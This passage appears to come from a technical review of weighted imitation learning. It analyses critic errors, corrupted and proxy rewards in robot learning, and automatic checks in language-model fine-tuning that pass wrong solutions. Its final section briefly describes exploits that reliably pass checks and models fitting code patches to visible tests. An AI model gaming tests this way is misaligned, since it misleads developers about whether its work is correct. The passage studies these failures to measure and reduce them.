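A more cautious in-sample method would avoid repeated bootstrapping by estimating only the value of the demonstrators' usual behaviour and improving on it once. The benchmark results in Feng and colleagues' paper suggest that this does much more harm than good on mazes, where the learner has to combine parts of different runs. A one-step method of this kind averaged 20.9 on mazes, while IQL averaged 63.0. On locomotion, the averages were 76.1 and 77.0.

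## How the weighting rule magnifies a critic's errors

The weighting rule determines how strongly an error in the advantage changes what the learner copies, so the same critic can produce a good policy under one rule and a bad one under another. Exponential weighting raises the weight of an overestimated action more than it lowers the weight of one underestimated by the same amount, so on average it favours actions with uncertain values. A binary filter limits the effect of any single error, but it accepts or rejects nearly average actions almost at random.

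### A bonus for uncertainty

Suppose the critic's estimate is A + e, where A is the true advantage and e is the error. The weight is then

exp((A + e)/T) = exp(A/T) · exp(e/T),

so the error multiplies the correct weight by exp(e/T). At T = 0.2, an overestimate of 0.4 multiplies the weight by 7.4, and an underestimate of the same size multiplies it by 0.14. The average of these two multipliers is 3.8, so errors that cancel out in the advantage do not cancel out in the weight.

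If the error follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the average multiplier is

exp( m/T + σ²/(2T²) ).

The first term comes from systematic overestimation or underestimation. The second remains even if the critic is right on average. The relative variance of the multiplier, meaning its variance divided by its squared average, is

exp(σ²/T²) − 1.

The table shows the results for T = 0.2 and m = 0.

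| Standard deviation of the error | Average multiplier | Relative variance | Equivalent rise in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 0.28 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 1.65 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 7.4 | 54 | 0.4 |

When σ is 0.4, half the multipliers are still below 1. The average is high because the largest 2% or so of errors account for half the total weight.

The last column, σ²/(2T), is the rise in true advantage that would increase the average weight as much as the critic's errors do. When a learner weights raw returns exponentially, lucky returns get a bonus of the same form. A critic averages out the luck, but its own uncertainty can reintroduce the bonus.

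Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) proved the corresponding result for AWR in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, which introduces a method called FOCAL. AWR's update for one recorded action is the action's weight times a direction that does not depend on the critic, so the same multiplier applies to the update. With σ = 0.2 in the example, the average update is 65% too large. With σ = 0.4, it is more than seven times the correct size. The absolute error also grows with exp(A/T), so it is largest for actions that really are good.

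The theorem assumes normally distributed errors and uncapped weights. It covers one recorded action at a time and averages over repeated trainings of the critic with different random starting points and data batches. A developer usually trains the critic once, so the error for a particular action may persist. The theorem doesn't show which action the policy will make most likely, because that depends on how the errors differ between actions.

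### Shared and unequal errors

If every action in a state has the same m and σ, the policy's preferences stay the same with enough data, as they do when luck affects all actions equally. But rarely recorded actions usually have a larger σ, because the critic has seen fewer of their outcomes.

Suppose demonstrators lift a can with a firm grip 90% of the time and a side grip 10% of the time. The firm grip succeeds 70% of the time and the side grip 50%, so plain cloning succeeds 68% of the time. The true advantages are +0.02 for the firm grip and −0.18 for the side grip. The critic is right on average about both grips, but its errors have a σ of 0.2 for the firm grip and 0.4 for the side grip. The can lies in many slightly different positions, the critic's errors vary from one position to the next, and the policy learns one average preference across them.

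At T = 0.2, correct weights would reduce the side grip's share from 10% to 3.9%. But the critic's errors add 0.1 to its estimate for the firm grip and 0.4 to its estimate for the side grip, so the side grip looks 0.1 better when it is 0.2 worse. The side grip's share rises to 15.5% instead, and the success rate falls to 66.9%, below that of plain cloning.

A higher temperature reduces the bonus, but it also weakens the correct preference. In this example, the weights favour the side grip at any temperature below 0.3. At the best temperature, 0.6, the side grip's share is still 8.6%.

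IQL takes the lower of two critics' values, which counteracts the bonus because it lowers uncertain estimates the most. If the two critics' errors were independent, this would cut the side grip's bonus at T = 0.2 from 0.4 to about 0.03.

### Random labels near zero

A filter that keeps only actions with a positive estimated advantage never gives an action a weight above 1. If the critic's errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, an action with true advantage A passes the filter with probability Φ(A/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. When σ is 0.2, an action with a true advantage of 0.4 passes 98% of the time, and one with an advantage of 0.02 passes 54% of the time.

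These mistakes often do little harm, because an action with an advantage near zero is about as good as the usual behaviour. But the filter can pass a worse action more often than a better one if the critic's error is larger for the worse action. An action with an advantage of −0.05 and a σ of 0.02 passes less than 1% of the time, while one with an advantage of −0.2 and a σ of 0.4 passes 31% of the time.

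Grigsby and Qi, whose critics estimated many advantages as near zero, tried two stricter filters in 2021. The first estimated each advantage several times and accepted an action only if a statistical test favoured it over the policy's own choice. The second used several networks trained to classify advantages as positive or negative, and accepted or rejected actions based on the networks' average confidence and disagreement. Neither filter improved final performance, although Grigsby and Qi thought their tasks might be too simple to reveal a benefit.

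Grigsby and Qi tested exponential weights with nine combinations of temperature (T) and scaling method on three simulated locomotion tasks. Standardising the critic's outputs with T = 0.1 produced the best of the nine scores on a walking task, 4,509, but the worst on a hopping task, 26. Raising T to about 0.33 gave 3,622 on the hopping task but only 1,046 on the walking task. They therefore used a binary filter in the rest of their experiments. They did not measure how much of the variation came from errors in the critic.

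### How many examples still count

Extreme weights also leave the policy with less data to learn from. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative as the weighted set:

ESS = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

The effective sample size of 256 equally weighted examples is 256. If one example has an estimated advantage 1 higher than the rest, at T = 0.2 it gets 148 times their weight, and the effective sample size drops to about 7. So a single overestimate can dominate a batch's update.

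Random errors reduce the effective sample size even if all the actions are equally good. In a large dataset with normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, the effective sample size is exp(−σ²/T²) times the number of examples. At T = 0.2, it is 37% of the number of examples when σ is 0.2, and 1.8% when σ is 0.4. In the second case, 100,000 demonstrated actions have an effective sample size of about 1,800.

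The effective sample size doesn't show whether the weights are right. Even a perfect critic would produce a low one if only a few actions were good, because it would concentrate the weight on them. Plain cloning has the highest possible effective sample size but uses no information about quality.

With a binary filter, the effective sample size is the number of actions that pass. Grigsby and Qi trained on batches of 512, so rejecting 90% of the actions, as their critics did in some cases, leaves about 51 per batch. This isn't necessarily an error, because their method compares recorded actions with a policy that may already be better than the data. Their prioritised sampling fills each batch with actions that recently had a high estimated advantage, and the filter checks these actions again before the policy copies them. If the two checks were independent, an exactly average action would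 pass both 25% of the time, compared with 50% for one check, but both use versions of the same critic, so the real reduction is smaller.

### Caps and normalised weights

A cap prevents a few large overestimates from dominating. The next table applies several rules to the two grips at T = 0.2.

| Rule | Side grip's share, correct advantages | Side grip's share, noisy advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 10% | 10% |
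| Exponential weight, no cap | 3.9% | 15.5% |
| Exponential weight, capped at 20 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| Exponential weight, capped at 5 | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Positive advantage only | 0% | 6.3% |

The lower cap works better here because the critic's errors are large, but it gives the same weight to every action that reaches it. With a cap of 20 and T = 0.2, an action with an advantage of 0.6 gets the same weight as one with an advantage of 1. Keswani and colleagues describe this as trading variance for bias.

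In *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026) capped the weights at 20 when training a small policy to imitate actions suggested by a vision-language model. Across six simulated environments, they found no consistent benefit over equal weights. On crossing an icy grid, the weighted version scored 0.10 and the equal-weight version 0.18. On matching cards, the scores were 1.00 and 0.98. Both differences were within the variation between training runs. They note that a critic may provide little information early in training, in which case weighted cloning behaves much like plain cloning.

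The scale of the advantages also depends on the task, and normalising them corrects for this. If a robot receives −1 per step, an action estimated to save 18 steps has an advantage of 18. At T = 0.2 its weight is exp(90), which is too large for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use. In a task where all rewards are small, the same temperature may give actions nearly equal weights.

Tang, He and colleagues (2026), in *AWLS*, rescale the advantages in each training batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The weight is exp(βÃ), where Ã is the rescaled advantage and β is 3. The largest weight is then at most R = exp(3), or about 20, times the smallest. They proved that the effective sample size of a batch of n examples is at least

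4nR/(1 + R)².

For a batch of 256, this minimum is 46.3. It occurs when about 5% of the examples have the highest weight and the rest have the lowest. The minimum holds however inaccurate the critic is, but it falls quickly as β rises, to 6.8 at β = 5.

On four simulated robot-hand tasks, success rates with rescaling were fairly stable across the values of β that Tang and colleagues tested. Without rescaling, performance was lower and fell further as β grew.

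Rescaling can also hide useful differences between actions or exaggerate meaningless ones. If one overestimated advantage is ten times as far above the lowest as the next highest is, all the other weights lie between 1 and 1.35, so the policy copies those actions almost equally. If every action in a batch is equally good, the estimates differ only because of the critic's errors. Rescaling stretches those errors over the full range, and the action with the largest overestimate gets 20 times the weight of the one with the largest underestimate.

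### Bounded weights with a wrong ranking

Suppose a state has two equally common actions and the critic ranks the worse one higher. If the worse action gets a normalised weight of 20 and the better one gets 1, the policy chooses the worse action 95% of the time, compared with 50% under plain cloning. The bound still holds despite this error, and Tang and colleagues state that it does not guarantee an accurate ranking. Randomly shuffling the advantages removed the method's gains, even though shuffled weights satisfy the same bound.

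Grigsby and Qi tested a binary filter on deliberately misleading data for a task in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill. Nine out of ten recorded actions came from a driver who turned back while making progress up the hill. The filter had screened out random actions when they made up the same share of the data, but it failed on these. Grigsby and Qi think it failed because the bad actions were concentrated in a small range of situations, which inflated the values. With prioritised sampling, the policy could solve the task, although the results varied widely.

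### Sampling in proportion to weight

A program can draw high-weight examples more often instead of multiplying each example's loss by its weight. Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) tested this as a correction to AWAC in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their AWAC implementation divides each weight by the total for its batch, so an example counts for less when its batch contains another high-weight example. This biases the update, and the weighting also makes it more variable. Drawing examples with probability proportional to exp(A/T) avoids both effects, except for a small bias that remains because the program doesn't refresh every stored advantage at each step.

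The test used data from simulated bodies that had learned several different tasks. Scores were totaled over four types of body, and a total of 400 would match the best recorded runs. AWAC's score fell from 356 to 276 when the training set also included data from other tasks. Larger networks brought it back to 356, while proportional sampling with the same networks scored 331. With five critics instead of two, AWAC scored 367 and proportional sampling scored 356. Cetin and colleagues concluded that the variance of AWAC's weights was not what limited its performance, and that network size mattered more.

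Proportional sampling has the same target policy as weighting. If an error multiplies an action's weight by seven, the program draws that action about seven times as often, and the policy learns the same wrong preference.

### Predicting the category directly

Many recent robot methods need only a "positive" or "negative" tag, which they get by estimating a value at two moments, subtracting one from the other and applying a threshold. If each value has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, subtraction raises the error's standard deviation to about 0.14, and cases near the threshold can easily get the wrong tag.

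*ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier, without an intermediate score, on pairs of video frames from ordinary successful demonstrations. A pair is positive if the second frame comes more than 30 frames after the first, and negative otherwise. The classifier then tags a moment in the mixed-quality training data by comparing it with the moment 50 frames earlier.

They compared the classifier with their own versions of the labelling rules from π*0.6 and χ0, using recordings in which people had marked deliberate retries and failures. On a bowl-stacking task, the classifier tagged 79% of the good frames as positive, compared with 71% for each of the other rules. About 98% of each method's positive tags were correct. On a key-hanging task, the classifier found 89% of the good frames, compared with 86% and 76% for the other rules, but it produced slightly more false positives.

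Less noise explains only part of this difference, because the other rules mark a fixed share of frames as positive. The π*0.6 version marks 70%. If only 5% of the frames were bad, even a score that ranked every frame correctly would mark only 74% of the good ones as positive. A better threshold might have removed much of the difference.

Robots trained with the new tags stacked bowls in 21 of 30 attempts, compared with 17 for the better of the other two rules, and hung a key in 12 of 30, compared with 10. These differences could easily be due to chance. A third task, opening a wardrobe door, gives stronger evidence that the choice of labelling rule matters. Robots succeeded in 43 of 50 attempts with the classifier's tags and in 32 with the π*0.6 version's, when both kinds of tag were fed to the policy in the same way.

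The classifier can still make mistakes near the boundary between its categories, and it cannot rank actions within a category. It also learns from elapsed time in successful runs, which Wang and colleagues describe as a measure of local progress rather than action quality.

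## Misspecified and corrupted rewards in control and robotics

A critic can fit its training data well and still produce bad weights if the recorded rewards are wrong. Sensors misread, and when nobody has labelled real progress, developers often base the reward on something easy to record, such as elapsed time. The harm depends more on whether the errors favour particular actions than on how many rewards are wrong.

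### Errors that dilute and errors that steer

Suppose a robot folding a shirt can pinch the cloth firmly or quickly. The firm pinch holds 80% of the time and the quick one 40%. Demonstrators use both equally often, so plain cloning succeeds 60% of the time. The learner clones only attempts labeled successful.

| Success label | Firm pinches that pass | Quick pinches that pass | Firm share after cloning | Success rate |
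|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 40% | 67% | 67% |
| A quarter of labels flipped at random | 65% | 45% | 59% | 64% |
| A quarter of labels wrong, all on firm pinches | 30% | 40% | 43% | 57% |
| Finished within two seconds | 30% | 90% | 25% | 50% |

If each label flips with probability ρ, an action that truly succeeds at rate q passes at rate ρ + (1 − 2ρ)q. Random flips therefore multiply the gap between two actions' success rates by 1 − 2ρ. Here the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20, but the firm pinch still passes more often.

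The same number of labeling errors does more harm when the errors depend on the action. Suppose the robot's hand blocks the camera during a firm pinch, so the checker marks five out of eight successful firm pinches as failures. A quarter of all labels are again wrong, but the learner now gives more weight to the quick pinch and does worse than plain cloning.

The two-second rule is a proxy that measures the wrong thing, and it does the most damage even though every label is accurate. In Russo's proxy formula, random flips leave the correlation at +1, while the camera fault and the two-second rule change it to −1. Extra demonstrations average out the random flips but only reinforce the other two errors.

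### How π*0.6 measures progress

Robots that fold laundry or make coffee rarely have a sensor for progress, so their developers have to estimate it. Amin and colleagues use their reward of −1 per step to train a value function that predicts the return from the camera images and the written command. The 670-million-parameter network gives a probability for each of 201 ranges of the return, and the average of that distribution is the value. For a run that will succeed, the value is roughly minus the number of steps left.

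The advantage of an action compares the predictions at two moments. Suppose the value function predicts 400 more steps now and 330 more after the next 50 steps. The robot has saved 20 steps compared with the usual pace:

−50 + (−330) − (−400) = +20.

If a grip slips and the prediction rises to 430 steps, the advantage is −80. During training, the program sometimes omits the advantage tag, so the policy also learns to act without one.

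These labels depend on the value function averaging over many episodes. It predicts the average time that runs take from a similarly crumpled shirt, so it can detect when a slip has slowed the run. A network that memorised each recording would give every action in a successful run an advantage of zero, because the true number of remaining steps falls by exactly 50 every 50 steps. Amin and colleagues also train the value function on some web data to prevent such overfitting.

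After training on demonstrations, the robot attempts the task, people judge the results, and both networks train again on all the data. Adding the robot's own attempts more than doubled successes per hour on the varied laundry and espresso tasks, and roughly halved the failure rate. But for fine-tuning on demonstrations alone, tagging every action as positive worked slightly better than using the value function's tags.

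Amin and colleagues also used the same data and value function for advantage-weighted regression. On T-shirts and shorts, the resulting policy reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly. It started from a model trained without tags, so the two methods differed in their starting model as well as in how they used the labels.

Another of their tests shows how strongly a success criterion can steer a policy. They counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if the collar faced up, and started from a position in which the earlier policy often failed to do this. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. A criterion that ignored the collar would have provided no signal for correcting this error.

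### Why elapsed time is a poor measure

A cheaper label needs no value function. It sets progress at frame t of an episode with T frames to t/T, so the first frame is near 0 and the last is 1. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UR-VC*, point out what happens when a developer turns this into an advantage over the next H frames:

(t + H)/T − t/T = H/T.

The result does not depend on t, so every frame in an episode gets the same advantage, whether the robot is smoothing the cloth or has just dropped it.

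Every frame in an episode gets the same label, which depends only on the episode's length. Over 50 frames, the advantage is 0.05 in an episode of 1,000 frames and 0.04 in one of 1,250. Tagging the top 20% of frames as positive would therefore tag every frame in the fastest episodes, including their slips, and none in the slower ones. This is just top-percentile filtering on speed, although fast episodes may contain fewer mistakes on average.

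Training a network to predict elapsed time from images helps somewhat, because the network averages over episodes. But Zhao and colleagues warn that it can inherit the bias of its labels. If some operators work slowly, or one garment takes longer to fold, the network may learn to infer progress from the operator's pace or the look of the fabric.

### Matching states across episodes

UR-VC corrects the time labels without training another model. An existing image network turns each frame into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes get similar lists. For each frame, UR-VC searches every other episode for the most similar frame whose time label is within 0.3 of the original frame's. It discards weak matches and averages the time labels of the rest. Each episode contributes at most one match, because neighbouring frames in an episode share the same timing error.

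Suppose a frame at elapsed time 0.55 shows a half-folded shirt, and matching frames in other episodes occur at 0.56 on average. The grip then slips, and the frame at 0.60 shows a wrinkled shirt, which other episodes reached at 0.45 on average. Progress measured by elapsed time rises by 0.05, while the corrected label falls by 0.11.

On 150 real episodes of flattening and folding cloth, 98% of frames had a close enough match. The corrected labels marked 13.4% of frames as regressions, while labels based on elapsed time would mark none. A frame counts as a regression if progress falls by more than 0.02 over the next 5% of the episode, or about 1.7 seconds.

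Nobody had marked the true setbacks in these recordings, so the 13.4% is not a measured error rate for elapsed time. Some regressions may come from bad matches, since two similar images can show different stages of a task. Others may be noise, since the corrected curves became about a third smoother as the search grew from 50 episodes to around 10,000. The method can also understate a large setback because it never moves a label by more than 0.3.

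Zhao and colleagues then trained two policies on the same 7,495 demonstrations, including 1,795 that show recovery from badly placed cloth. They trained one without advantage tags. For the other, they tagged the 20% of frames with the highest corrected advantage as positive. The policy trained without tags succeeded in 131 of 180 attempts (73%), and the one trained with tags succeeded in 142 of 180 (79%).

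A rough 95% interval for this 6-point difference runs from −3 to +15, so the tags may have had no effect. The interval leaves out variation between training runs, because each policy was trained only once. Eight of the 11 extra successes came on one of the six table surfaces, a light-yellow cloth, and the tagged policy did slightly worse on a blue-grey cloth. Neither policy used uncorrected time labels, so the test cannot show that the correction itself helped.

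### When wrong rewards do no harm

The best evidence against worrying about wrong rewards comes from *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, in which Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies on standard datasets. Many of the policies were trained with deliberately wrong rewards (zero everywhere, random, or the true reward with its sign reversed), and many of these still did well.

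In one task, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. On medium-quality data, plain cloning scored 53, where 100 is expert performance. ATAC, a critic-based method with strong pessimism, scored 85 with the true reward, 94 with zero rewards and 92 with reversed rewards.

Li and colleagues explain this through pessimism and data coverage. A pessimistic method assigns very low values to whatever lies outside the data. They proved that, with enough pessimism, such a method approximately maximizes the recorded reward under the constraint of staying within the recorded states and actions over the long run. They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

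Whether pessimism leads to good behaviour depends on the data. The hopper's episodes end when it falls, so the longest runs in the medium data are also the best. A reversed reward makes falling attractive, because falling stops the losses. But Li and colleagues removed the recorded falls before training on wrong rewards, so a fall leads out of the data, where the pessimistic penalty outweighs any gain in reward, leaving only policies that keep hopping.

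The effect weakens when the data contain many ways to survive. On hopper data from a whole training history, including both good and bad behavior, ATAC scored 102 with the true reward and 48 with the reversed one. In the half-cheetah running task, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so survival doesn't distinguish good behavior from bad. On a mixture of medium and expert data for this task, ATAC scored 92 with the true reward, 46 with zero rewards and 41 with reversed ones, while plain cloning scored 68.

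### Does the protection extend to weighted imitation?

Weighted imitation has a simpler protection. If every reward is zero, every correct advantage is zero and every exponential weight is 1, so the method reduces to plain behavior cloning and its performance depends on the average quality of the demonstrations. It lacks the long-term caution that made ATAC outperform cloning, because copying recorded actions one at a time can still lead to states the data don't cover.

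Reversed rewards are different, because they carry information that points the wrong way. Li and colleagues included IQL, which trains its policy by advantage-weighted cloning. The half-cheetah gives the cleanest comparison:

| Half-cheetah data | Plain cloning | IQL, true reward | IQL, zero | IQL, random | IQL, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 42 | 50 | 39 | 42 | 35 |
| Medium, whole training history | 36 | 44 | 36 | 35 | 18 |
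| Medium and expert mixed | 68 | 95 | 57 | 71 | 38 |
| Expert | 93 | 97 | 93 | 93 | 89 |

IQL mostly performs about the same as plain cloning when rewards are zero or random, but much worse than cloning when rewards are reversed and the data contain both good and bad actions. On expert data, even reversed rewards do little harm, because there is hardly any bad behaviour to favour.

The table probably understates the harm, because Li and colleagues used the true score to choose IQL's temperature and expectile separately for each kind of reward. A developer with wrong rewards would not have that score.

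The hopper and a similar two-legged walker are less informative about IQL. On the walker's training-history data, IQL scored 58 with the true reward and 0.2 with the reversed one. But it scored only 0.7 with the true reward once the recorded falls were removed, so removing the falls may alone explain the drop to 0.2.

Demonstrations from trained robot operators resemble the expert data more than the mixed data, which may be one reason better progress labels have so far produced only small gains in cloth folding. Benchmark results are also harder to interpret. The Decision Transformer scored between 62 and 64 on the medium hopper data with every reward tested, right or wrong, so its score there is not evidence that it uses the reward. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control.

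### Datasets with some corrupted entries

Real datasets are more likely to have some wrong entries than to have every reward reversed. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, altered 30% of the recorded steps in three simulated tasks. They corrupted the state, action, reward or next state, one at a time, with changes that were either random or chosen to do damage. The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the loss compared with clean data.

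| Method | Random corruption | Damaging corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 24 (0.4%) | 21 (13%) |
| EDAC, a pessimistic method with many critics | 24 (69%) | 22 (71%) |
| CQL | 36 (42%) | 27 (67%) |
| IQL | 44 (31%) | 33 (46%) |
| Robust IQL, their own method | 60 (17%) | 56 (22%) |

Cloning's scores drop the least because it ignores rewards and next states, but they are low to begin with. IQL keeps more of its performance than the other existing critic-based methods. To find out why, Yang and colleagues kept IQL's value learning but replaced its weighted cloning with a policy that follows the critic's gradient. That version scored close to zero in a test with all four elements corrupted. Copying recorded actions limits how much a bad critic can harm the policy.

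The results for corrupted rewards fit a calculation of how much of the true reward remains on average. Reversing the sign of a random 30% of the rewards leaves each action with an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times its true reward. Reversing and doubling them leaves 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Replacing them with random numbers that average zero leaves 0.7, however large those numbers are.

| Corruption of 30% of rewards | True reward left on average | IQL, walker | IQL, hopper |
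|---|---|---|---|
| Random, between −30 and 30 | 0.7 | 65 | 70 |
| Random, between −60 and 60 | 0.7 | 56 | 62 |
| Sign reversed | 0.4 | 74 | 57 |
| Sign reversed and doubled | 0.1 | 23 | 25 |
| (Plain cloning) | | 16 | 20 |

Doubling the size of the random errors lowers IQL's score by 8 or 9 points. Doubling the size of the reversed rewards lowers it by 51 points on the walker and 33 on the hopper, which brings it close to cloning's score. IQL's temperature stayed the same, so smaller advantages also made the weights more equal. The individual scores are noisy, especially on the hopper, but the pattern holds on both tasks. If more than a third of the rewards were reversed and doubled, the average reward would have the opposite sign from the true reward.

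Wrong next states hurt performance more than wrong rewards. When next states were randomly changed, IQL scored 1.3 on the hopper, far below cloning. A wrong next state can have a wildly wrong value, which gives the critic a few extreme training targets. IQL makes this worse by taking the lower of two critics' estimates, which keeps pulling the values down.

Robust IQL trains the critic with the Huber loss instead of squared error. For large errors, the Huber loss grows linearly rather than quadratically. Robust IQL also rescales the states and uses a low quantile of several estimates where IQL uses the lower of two. It scored 52 on the same hopper test. Yang and colleagues tuned Robust IQL's settings for each task and type of corruption but left IQL's fixed, so some of the advantage may come from tuning.

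Tests like these can miss part of the damage. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that corrupted data also spreads a policy's probability onto poor actions, and that this happens more with Robust IQL than with IQL. The spread has little effect on the results of an offline evaluation that always takes the most probable action, but it matters once the policy samples its actions, as it does when exploring to collect new data.

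A method by He and colleagues reduces the chance of choosing an action with a negative estimated advantage, especially if the policy rarely proposes it. It improved results by about 13.6% over the method it extends, but it still relies on a critic that learned from the corrupted data.

### How much a learner can recover

Yang and colleagues also bounded the loss that corruption causes in IQL. Apart from ordinary imitation errors, the policy's value falls by at most

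2R/(1 − γ)² · √(Mζ/N),

where R is the largest reward, γ the discount, N the number of recorded steps and ζ the total corruption over all of them. M measures coverage: it is large if the policies IQL aims for often take actions that are rare in the data. The proof assumes that the learner already has the correct state values.

The corruption term in the bound shrinks with more data only if the total corruption grows more slowly than the dataset. If a fixed share of the entries is wrong, more data does not reduce the term. The term is proportional to the square root of that share, so halving the share lowers it by only 29%. Yang and colleagues note that Zhang, Chen, Zhu and Sun found the same square-root dependence in 2022 for a different algorithm.

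The bound is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a policy's discounted return is at most 100. Even with perfect coverage (M = 1), the bound drops below 100 only if fewer than one reward in 80,000 is wrong by a full point, so it gives no useful guarantee at a corruption rate of 30%, where IQL often still works in the experiments.

No algorithm can correct errors that leave no trace in the data. Suppose demonstrators use a firm pinch in 5% of recordings, and a camera fault marks all of those as failures. Only 5% of the labels are affected, but the dataset is identical to one in which the firm pinch never works. Robust statistics do not help, because the guarantee for the Huber loss allows very large errors only if they average zero for every state and action, and the camera fault's errors do not. The developer needs another source of information, such as a second camera or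 a person who checks a sample of the firm pinches.

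## Automatic success checks that pass the wrong solutions

A program can often judge a language model's work more easily than a person or a camera can judge a robot's. It can compare the final answer with a known one or run code against tests. But these checks pass some wrong solutions, and a model that trains on those solutions copies their errors. Scattered errors lower the quality of the training data, and their share rises steeply on hard problems. An exploit that reliably passes the check is more dangerous, because later training can turn it from a rare behaviour into the model's usual one.

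### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model writes several attempts at each problem, and the developer trains a model to imitate the attempts that pass a check. For example, *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) drew 16 attempts at each mathematics problem and dropped every problem for which no attempt reached the correct final answer.

The method gives a whole solution a weight of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails, which makes it filtered cloning with a success label. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes it as reward-weighted fine-tuning and lists STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as well-known methods that follow the same pattern. Robotics researchers call it filtered behavioural cloning. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) uses it as a baseline, running a robot policy 30 times on each task and fine-tuning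 the policy on its successful runs.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain that imitating successes works well because it maximises a lower bound on the average reward. If the reward is whether a solution passes the check, however, the bound applies to how often solutions pass, not how often they are correct.

### How many of the kept solutions are wrong

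Suppose a fraction p of the attempts are right, and the check passes a fraction a of the right ones and b of the wrong ones. The wrong share of the kept solutions is

(1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts are correct, and a check passes 95% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It keeps 95 correct solutions and 45 wrong ones, so about 32% of the kept solutions are wrong, even though the check classifies 95% of all attempts correctly.

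| Attempts that are right | Wrong share of kept solutions, b = 5% | Wrong share of kept solutions, b = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 32% | 9% |
| 5% | 50% | 17% |
| 1% | 84% | 51% |

Filtering still improves the data in every row. At 10%, for instance, plain cloning would copy a set that is 90% wrong.

The overall share of wrong solutions can hide the problem, because most kept solutions come from easy problems. If a model attempts two problems equally often, solving one 90% of the time and the other 1%, only 6% of all kept solutions are wrong, but 84% of those kept for the hard problem are wrong. If a developer keeps equal numbers of solutions for each problem so that the easy one doesn't dominate, the overall share of wrong solutions rises to 42%.

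Deng and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model almost always failed about 18% of the problems in one dataset. If a model never solves a problem, any solution kept for that problem is wrong. If the check passes each wrong attempt with 5% probability, independently of the others, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 attempts passes.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

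A check on the final answer passes solutions whose errors cancel out or that end in a lucky guess. Studies can find very different rates of these false positives in the same set of solutions, depending on what they count as an error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) labels the answer and the reasoning separately, and counts any false statement in the reasoning as an error, even if it is irrelevant or the solution later corrects it. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), annotators look for conceptual errors and missing steps, and are allowed to ignore minor slips that don't affect the answer.

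The answer format also affects how many lucky guesses pass. Suppose a model solves 10% of problems and guesses at random on the rest. With four answer options, guesses make up 69% of the solutions that pass. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, they make up less than 1%.

Successful coding runs also contain bad steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label each step in 10,000 runs of a coding agent, a program that edits files and runs commands to fix a bug. The model marked 4.1% of the steps in successful runs as harmful, compared with 7.1% in failed runs. The true shares are probably higher, because on a hand-labelled sample the model marked fewer than half as many steps as harmful as people did.

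### Patches that pass weak tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues, each with tests for judging a proposed patch. One issue requires a program to give a database password to a function that accepts only text. The original tests try only text passwords, so they accept 25 patches that fail on a numeric password. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* and found many such cases. They examined 100 of the patches that their tests newly rejected and classified 47 as having wrong logic and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handle the main case but miss others.

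*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects results from several audits. The table combines three of those results with Yu and colleagues' finding.

| Patches and the check they passed | Stricter check | Patches that failed it |
|---|---|---|
| 877 patches, benchmark tests | All the developers' tests | 68 (7.8%) |
| 11,041 patches, benchmark tests | Yu and colleagues' tests | 2,184 (19.8%) |
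| 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, model-written tests | Benchmark's hidden tests | 50 (21.8%) |
| 176 patches by GPT-4o, model-written tests | Benchmark's hidden tests | 58 (33.0%) |

The rates depend heavily on which patches an audit includes. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that 15.7% of passing patches were wrong, but only on the 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests it had already found insufficient. Yu and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on all 11,041 patches and rejected about 1%.

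These percentages are shares of the passing patches, whereas a false-pass rate is the share of wrong patches that pass. Under Yu and colleagues' tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the new tests are right, 37.8% of its patches were wrong and the original tests passed 44% of those, far more than the 5% in the earlier example. If a model solved 10% of the tasks and the false-pass rate were the same, about 80% of the patches in its training set would be wrong. The real share could be lower, because a weaker model may make cruder mistakes that the tests catch more often.

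Models can revise their patches after seeing test results, but the additional patches that pass can still be wrong. In the study with model-written tests, revision gave each model 22 more passing patches, while the number of wrong patches among those that passed rose by 14 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 13 for GPT-4o. Two likely reasons are that the tasks left after the first attempt were harder and that the models could fit their patches to the tests they saw.

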